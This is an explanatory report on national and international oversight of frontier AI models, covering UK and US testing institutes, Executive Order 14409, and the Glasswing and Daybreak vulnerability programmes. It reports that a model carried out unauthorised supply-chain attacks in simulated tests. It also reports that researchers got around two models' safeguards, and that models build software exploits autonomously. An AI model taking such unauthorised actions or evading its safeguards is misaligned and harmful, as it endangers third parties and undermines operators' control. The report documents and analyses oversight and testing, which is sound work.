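# National and international oversight of frontier AI models: government safety testing and early access

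## What frontier AI oversight is and who carries it out

Frontier AI oversight means examining the most capable AI models for serious dangers and deciding how to respond to the results. Developers do much of this work themselves. Since 2023 governments have also done some of it, mostly through small technical institutes that get access to new models before the public does and test what harm people could do with them and what harm the models might do unprompted. The two most discussed institutes are run by Britain and the United States, and both depend on the cooperation of the companies whose models they test. Governments disagree about whether relying on this cooperation is enough and whether each country should do its own testing.

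### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The definition moves with the technology. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the signatories meant models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and a model that met this test in 2023 would be nowhere near the frontier now. (They also included narrower systems that could do comparable harm, such as a model for one branch of biology.)

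A definition based on capability stays current as models change, but somebody has to test a model to know whether a rule covers it. US Executive Order 14409, for example, covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A numerical threshold, such as a fixed amount of computing power used in training, would be easier to apply but would go out of date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, also uses capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power. Its definition includes agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. Including agents matters for testing because the same model is more dangerous with access to a company's network than in a chat window.

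Few companies build frontier models, mainly because training one takes very large amounts of data and computing power, and few can pay for the chips and the people. Ten companies took part in the session on testing at the 2023 summit, which gives an idea of how small the field is. They were eight American firms (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, and Mistral AI of France. No Chinese developer took part, but Chinese firms now build strong models. They often publish them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Governments cannot recall such a model once copies are in circulation.

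Most countries have no frontier developer of their own. Their citizens use models from abroad, and their governments have to rely on tests done by others or ask a foreign company for access.

### The dangers that governments test for

The Bletchley signatories divided the dangers of frontier AI into deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Government testing has mostly covered these dangers.

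Cyberattacks are the most concrete risk. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker break in, at a speed and scale that few human teams could match. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes expertise that few people have, and a model that explains each step and helps fix mistakes might put such weapons within reach of many more people. Evaluators try to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do with a library and a search engine.

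Loss of human control, which is harder to define, covers cases in which a model takes actions that its operators did not ask for and might not be able to stop. The World Internet Conference also includes deception and self-replication. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on, so the damage spreads to everyone who installs it. The simulated attacks are evidence of how the model tends to behave, but they don't by themselves show that it would escape control in ordinary use.

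The two leading governments describe their priorities differently. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then Britain's science secretary, named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the British institute's concerns. Neither list includes loss of control, though the American "such as" allows for other risks and the British institute went on testing for it. Official lists are therefore only a rough guide to what evaluators do.

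Many harms from AI are not on these lists because not every harm calls for testing before release. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by how urgent they are, how widely their consequences could spread, and how easily those consequences could be undone. It recommends a quick response after the event for frequent but fairly localised harms. It reserves testing before release and prepared means of intervention for urgent dangers whose consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. An engineered disease fits that description much better than a fraudulent phone call does.

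### How the testing bodies arose

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted governments and AI companies at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He said at its close that only the developers had tested new models until then, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* includes his remark and suggests that the participants wanted different things. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wanted widely accepted testing procedures and an investigation of every significant incident.

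The summit produced two documents. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about risks and the need to cooperate. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union joined the companies in a statement on testing, which, unlike the declaration, included a specific response to the risks. China's vice minister of science and technology had signed the declaration, but China was absent on the second day and did not sign the testing agreement, according to the *Oman Observer*'s *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*.

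Under the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government in the narrower group accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in its own country, before and after deployment and within its own legal framework. Evaluating a model developed in California is therefore primarily a job for the US government. Governments would plan to share results with the countries where people will use the model, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately", and those countries remained responsible for protecting their own citizens. The statement did not create a legal duty to test models.

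Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute's first task was to build a testing process in time for the following year's models. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. He wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications. By December 2025 the institute had published a report on trends across more than 30 frontier systems.

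The American body has changed its name more often. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute signed its first company agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements.

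In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government remained committed to standards but, in Carvao's (2025) view, shifted its emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". The centre continued testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

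The latest name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Given the timing, the order is probably the reason for the new name. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) pointed out that in the order it means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. CAISSI tests the same kind of models as CAISI did.

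The US centre receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that also reports concerns about the centre's independence from the White House. This is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, even though the United States has most of the frontier developers and Britain has few.

### Seeing a model, testing it and stopping its release

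Early access, pre-release testing and the power to block a release are separate, though news reports often conflate them. A government can have early access to a model without testing it before release, and it can have access and run tests without having the power to block the release.

Early access is the use of a model before it is generally available. The user may be a government or a trusted partner, which is an outside organisation, such as a utility or a security firm, chosen to receive the model early. If a model is good at finding software flaws, an electricity company could use it to repair its control systems before criminals get hold of the same model. That may be very valuable, but the company has not examined whether the model is safe to release.

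In pre-release testing, evaluators measure a model's dangerous capabilities and check its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. Both measurements are necessary because a model capable of giving dangerous help may refuse reliably, or it may refuse only until a user rephrases the request. People confuse testing with early access because testers need access to the model to do this work.

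The power to stop a release comes from law. A medicines regulator can stop a company from selling a new drug because the law requires the regulator's approval first. The equivalent for AI is licensing, a rule that nobody may release a model, or even train one, without a government's permission. A law can also require a company to assess its model and report on it without requiring permission to release it. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025.

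The agreements of August 2024 gave the American institute access to models and the opportunity to test them, but no power to block a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that they were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. If the institute had found that a new model gave real help with making a nerve agent, it could have warned the company and suggested changes, but the memorandum would not have prevented the company from releasing the model. The institute still had some influence, because a company that ignored such a warning would be taking a considerable risk with its reputation and its government contracts. The British AI Security Institute is in a similar position. It describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading systems before their public release and informs governments of its findings.

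### National, coordinated and international oversight

National oversight means that one government examines models with its own staff and for its own purposes. The American centre's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was national oversight even though the model is Chinese, because an American agency chose the questions and reported the answers.

In coordinated national oversight, several governments keep their own testing bodies and agree to work together. An example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have tested AI agents jointly, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. Each member still answers to its own government. Mutual recognition would go further, with one country accepting another's test results in place of its own.

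Such coordination depends on what members want from it. In 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, promised that the American and British institutes would work "in lockstep". CAISI's official tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Under those instructions the centre can still run joint tests with other countries, but it would struggle to agree to common rules that bind American companies.

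International oversight gives some of the authority to a body that belongs to many states. The nearest example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026. Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development. Full international oversight is still a proposal. The World Internet Conference's survey of governance practice covers this organisation and a United Nations scientific panel on AI, but it describes no international body that tests frontier models before release or can block their release.

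National oversight is thin in most places. The same survey assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The survey will have missed anything governments do in secret, which could be a good deal in this field, but the general pattern is believable because it is much easier to found an institute than to staff it with people who can test a frontier model.

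### Four positions

Supporters of voluntary national testing say that an expert government institute with early access can find dangers quickly and adapt as models change, without waiting for a legislature. Supporters of company self-policing, which Trump urged on the leading developers in September 2026, say that the people who build a model understand it best and can correct it faster than any agency. Supporters of binding national law reply that a company can abandon a promise as soon as it becomes expensive, and that companies under commercial pressure will comply only if the law imposes duties with penalties or, in some versions, requires a licence. Supporters of international agreement argue that a dangerous model from one country can harm every other country, so even strict national rules will fail if developers elsewhere do not have to follow them.

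## How the United States tests models before release under voluntary agreements

The US government has two arrangements for examining a frontier model before the public can use it. The older one is a set of agreements between individual companies and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The newer one is a framework under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The framework deals with cyber capabilities and lets selected outside organisations use a model early. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, makes its central decision. A company can join either arrangement or both, and faces no formal penalty for staying out of either.

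### CAISI's agreements with five companies

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CAISI had renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta and Amazon, which had joined the testing session at Bletchley, were not among the five.

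According to NIST, these agreements are meant to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total does not show how thorough each evaluation was, and CAISI may have evaluated some models more than once.

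Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If an evaluator asks the ordinary version to break into a water company's control system and it refuses, the safeguards worked for that request, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have done it. A version without safeguards will try, and the evaluator can see how far it gets. This version is roughly what a criminal would have after getting around the safeguards, or a foreign spy after stealing the model's parameters. Testing it alone would overstate the danger of the product as sold, so a full assessment needs both versions. When a company supplies only the protected version, CAISI may well underestimate what the model can do.

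The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which are government systems that only people with security clearance can use. This is probably because some of the most informative test questions, such as those about weapons or weak points in government networks, are secret. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes. This gives CAISI access to specialists it could not afford to employ.

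The public learns little from these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models and to send the results through internal government channels, according to Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026). Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributed the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. Both reports come from minor outlets, but ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which fits their account. By then CAISI had no permanent leader, and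 its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The text of Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Much of it concerns the government's own computer security, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

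The benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, which evaluators use to compare models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The order gives no reason for classifying it, but two are obvious. If the benchmark were public, foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the United States most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The agencies also set a secret threshold, and a model whose capabilities pass it is a covered frontier model. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company can't tell from the order whether its next model will be covered.

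The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The phrase "such a determination" comes straight after the threshold in the order, so the NSA director certainly sets the threshold. The NSA director most likely also decides which models have crossed it, since somebody has to apply the threshold before a developer can get an answer. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlighted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

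The order does not require a company to hand over a model. If a company refused, the NSA would presumably have to wait until the model was on sale and test it then. Breaking Defense (2026) described the NSA's oversight as the one part of the system that companies cannot opt out of, which is true in the sense that the NSA must build and maintain its benchmark whether or not any company cooperates.

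Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to give the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this to 30 days before public release, but the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. The order doesn't set the length of the period between then and public release, so the government could have the model to itself for 30 days and then share it with the partners for several more weeks. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered a week would still be within the terms of the order.

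The order provides for access without specifying what the government will do with it, though the framework must include rules on "use", confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Testing is the obvious use, but the government has others in mind for frontier models. On 5 June Trump issued a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

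The developer and the government select the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, banking and healthcare. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get cybersecurity help, including covered models "where appropriate". The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements over a partner, and critics have objected to the influence this gives officials.

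Section 2 required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA by 2 July. The clearinghouse handles software flaws found by any model or person. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. It is needed because of the number of flaws AI can find. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* mentioned AI that can discover 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in a month. No maker could deal with that many reports at once, especially if several organisations scanned the same program and reported the same flaws. Participation by companies is also voluntary. Funding was uncertain in July, when the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically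 requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Under the last part of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what agencies can do under section 3, but it would not stop Congress from passing a licensing law. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the administration would in any case have needed statutory authority to create a permit system by executive order, and the order does not invoke any.

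Companies that take part get little legal protection from the order. Its general provisions create no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue under the order, although it might have a claim under a separate confidentiality agreement.

### The May draft and the 90-day review

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned the president and reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice and slow American companies in their race with China.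 Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, compared with up to 30 in the signed order. Reports conflict on whether the draft made this review mandatory. The Next Web described it as a "90-day mandatory pre-release review period" and wrote that the draft would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models.

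The text of the draft order shows that the 90-day review was not mandatory, at least in the version that Trump declined to sign. The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced in full, describes a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" provide access. It also contains the clause on licensing, word for word as Trump later signed it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars, read the draft as voluntary in May, before the signed version existed. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The signed version shortened the review period and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

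The confusion may have come from proposals circulating a few weeks earlier. In early May the White House was considering a formal government review of all new models, although some officials wanted first access without the power to block releases, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials were also discussing a plan to make testing compulsory, but only for models that federal, state and local governments use. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would have led those tests.

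How much the companies gained from the delay is debatable. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry but thought that Sacks had "lost the war", because the rest of the order survived. The shorter period makes the government's job more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six reviews under way at any one time with a 90-day period and about two with a 30-day period, if every model were covered and every review ran to its limit.

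### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but would not describe its contents, giving no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

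The next day White House staff went through the framework with industry representatives. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but companies not invited to the meeting had to rely on leaks. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

The fullest account of the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to Axios after the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose parameters the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This leaked definition does not match the order, which judges models only by their cyber capabilities. The definition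 may be broader than the order because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, but it is narrower in leaving out open-weight models, which the order does not exempt.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, but the government could review them before publication, while they are still on their developers' computers. Such a review would be worth more than a review of a closed model, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is published. The practical reason for leaving these models out, that the government can't control access to a model anyone can download, applies only after publication. Officials seem to have seen the problem, since they told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative news site the Daily Signal.

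Axios' sources also said officials would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes sense because further training can change what a model can do, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems.

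The administration decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which observers had expected to see. The White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, but the need for secrecy is less clear for the rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, which a company has to know before it can sensibly decide whether to hand over its most valuable product. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Officials had also told companies that they would hold a public event about it later in August.

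By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the rules, and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That month, Trump urged the leading developers to police themselves. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether a company that joins may still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain, whose institute also relies on early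 access to American models. No later publication of the framework has come to light.

### One model from first test to release

Suppose an imaginary American company, Alder, finishes training a closed model in early September 2026 and wants to offer it to the public on 2 December. Alder has an agreement with CAISI and has also decided to use the framework. The order sets only the 30-day limit, so the other dates are guesses at a plausible schedule.

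On 8 September Alder gives CAISI a version of the model without safeguards. CAISI's evaluators start measuring how much it helps with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. This work falls under Alder's own agreement with CAISI and can continue through the autumn.

On 14 September Alder asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. Alder's engineers have run their own hacking tests, but they don't know the threshold. The NSA runs the classified benchmark on the model, and on 28 September it tells Alder that the model is covered. The order sets no deadline for this answer, so a slow reply could disrupt Alder's plans before the 30 days begin.

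Alder intends to give the model to trusted partners on 4 November, so the 30-day period can start on 5 October. Officials store and examine the model on a secure system. Meanwhile, they and Alder agree on the partners, such as a regional electricity company and two security firms. Under the May draft, the government could have had access from 6 August, before Alder had finished training the model. If Alder had waited for a finished model and then allowed the full 90 days from 5 October, the partners would have received it on 3 January 2027.

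On 4 November the partners get the model. The electricity company uses it to search its control software and finds a serious flaw in a component that hundreds of other utilities also use. It reports the flaw to the clearinghouse, which confirms it, puts it near the top of the list and works with the component's maker to get a patch to everyone affected. On 2 December Alder releases the model. By then, with luck, most of the utilities have installed the patch, so a criminal who uses the model to find the same flaw can exploit it in fewer places.

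The sequence is less clear if the review goes badly. Suppose that on 20 October officials conclude that the model can break into bank networks with almost no human help. They can tell Alder and ask it to strengthen the safeguards or wait, and a responsible company probably would. If Alder refuses, the order doesn't allow them to stop the release. Mitchell (2026) had reported in an earlier *SCOOP* of 20 May that the draft would put off deciding what to do about a model that the review found dangerous, and the signed order doesn't settle the matter either.

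### What a company risks by declining

Alder could also have declined to take part in the framework. The order sets no fine or other penalty for declining, and a court would probably strike down a penalty imposed without a statute. The practical risks are harder to measure. A legal analysis on Mondaq named national security scrutiny and damage to the company's reputation as risks, and concluded that participation might be close to mandatory in practice. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions similarly said that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

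Critics who disagree about most other questions in AI policy have said the framework amounts to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made this argument. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

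The administration has shown that it is willing to act against a developer without a licensing law. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Earlier that year, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. These cases are weak evidence of what happens to a company that declines a review, because both companies already had testing agreements with CAISI. If anything, they suggest that cooperation doesn't protect a company from restrictions.

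A company that declines also cannot use the framework to influence which organisations get early access, and it may learn only after release that the NSA considers its model dangerous. Banks and utilities might be slower to buy a model that the government has not examined.

Taking part also has drawbacks, most obviously delay, because a company that waits for a review releases its model later than a rival that doesn't. The Congressional Research Service expected that participants might face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to make it misbehave. It also warned that a government store of sensitive information about models and cyber threats could attract hackers. Joining is probably still the safer choice for a large American developer that sells to federal agencies. A small company that has never seen the framework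 can't easily judge whether joining is safer. A Chinese developer has no reason to seek Washington's favor, and Axios' source said, "China doesn't care about that."

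## The case for national testing and early access

Supporters of national testing and early access give six reasons for the system, even though it is voluntary and each country's version applies only within its borders. Governments know things about threats that companies don't. Early access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the model. The state where a developer is based has legal power over that developer. National bodies can act now, while a treaty would take years and might never come. National bodies also answer to voters and courts. Finally, countries that try different rules can learn from one another's results.

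Few people hold all six. The Trump administration relies mainly on early access and its opposition to global governance. Anthropic supports national testing but also wants an international arrangement.

### Governments know about threats that companies do not

Rishi Sunak argued in a London speech a few days before the Bletchley summit that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. A biologist at an AI company can check a model's answers against published research, but that won't reveal the unpublished step that earlier weapons programmes failed at. A model that helps someone past that step is much more dangerous than one that repeats textbook material. The NSA likewise knows some of the methods that foreign intelligence services use to break into networks, which is presumably why Order 14409 put it in charge of the cyber benchmark.

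Some companies accept the case for national testing or early access. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. OpenAI would reserve national-security review for the federal government and make CAISI its central testing body. Meta rejects pre-release review but would send the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. This would also combine secret and commercial knowledge.

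In the best-known American intervention so far, however, the important information came from a company. Rasser (2026) described the sequence in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Within about a day, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. When a government withholds such details, a developer cannot check the claim or fix the problem.

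A supporter of national testing can reply that officials acted on Amazon's findings because they had no proper process for testing them. An evaluator with security clearance can tell a company that its model completes a dangerous task without revealing how the government knows the task is dangerous. The case for such evaluators is most convincing for biological and chemical weapons, where the most sensitive knowledge is secret, and weaker for cyberattacks, because private researchers find many of the important flaws. Secrecy also supports a lasting national role, since few governments would hand their weapons secrets to an international inspectorate.

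### Project Glasswing

The best evidence on early access comes from two programmes that companies set up themselves. Anthropic launched the first, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, says Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help.

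The partners quickly found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

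Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Few of the checked reports were therefore false alarms, but the model overrated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws. One real flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. The model built an attack on it that would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The flaw now has a patch.

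By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after each project, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. Anthropic answered that it could not describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, and that most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs.

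The gap between reports and patches was still wide on 2 November, when Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 629, about 12% of the number reported. Many of the reports were less than 90 days old, so the repair period still explained part of the gap. The dashboard doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches, which protect nobody until they are installed.

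Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted even fewer repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Only 15 of them were new since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period. Garrity called this "a staggering failure". The ledger's number is lower than the dashboard's, probably because the ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends and Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches.

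Neither figure covers the partners' repairs to their own software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the whole project had led to only 217 fixes, but that can't be right because Mozilla alone fixed more than that in one version of Firefox. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This might mean that most of the flaws were of little use to criminals, or that defenders fixed them in time.

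### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, put more emphasis on repairs. *Daybreak* (2026), dated 22 June, reported that the company's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had classed more than 500,000 as fixed.

These totals are far larger than Anthropic's but not directly comparable, because they include findings of any severity and many of the users were repairing code they controlled. Anthropic also saw fast patching when customers used one of its generally available models on their own software, fixing over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI did not say how many of the repairs depended on a restricted model. Its totals are good evidence that AI speeds up patching, but weak evidence that defenders need a model before everyone else.

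A case from October is closer to what supporters of early access have in mind. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* recounts how the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Over two months, PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while OpenAI, Cloudflare and others prepared protections, so that defences were in place before the public learned of the flaw. Another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently during this work. If an attacker had found it too, websites would have been exposed while the defences were still being prepared.

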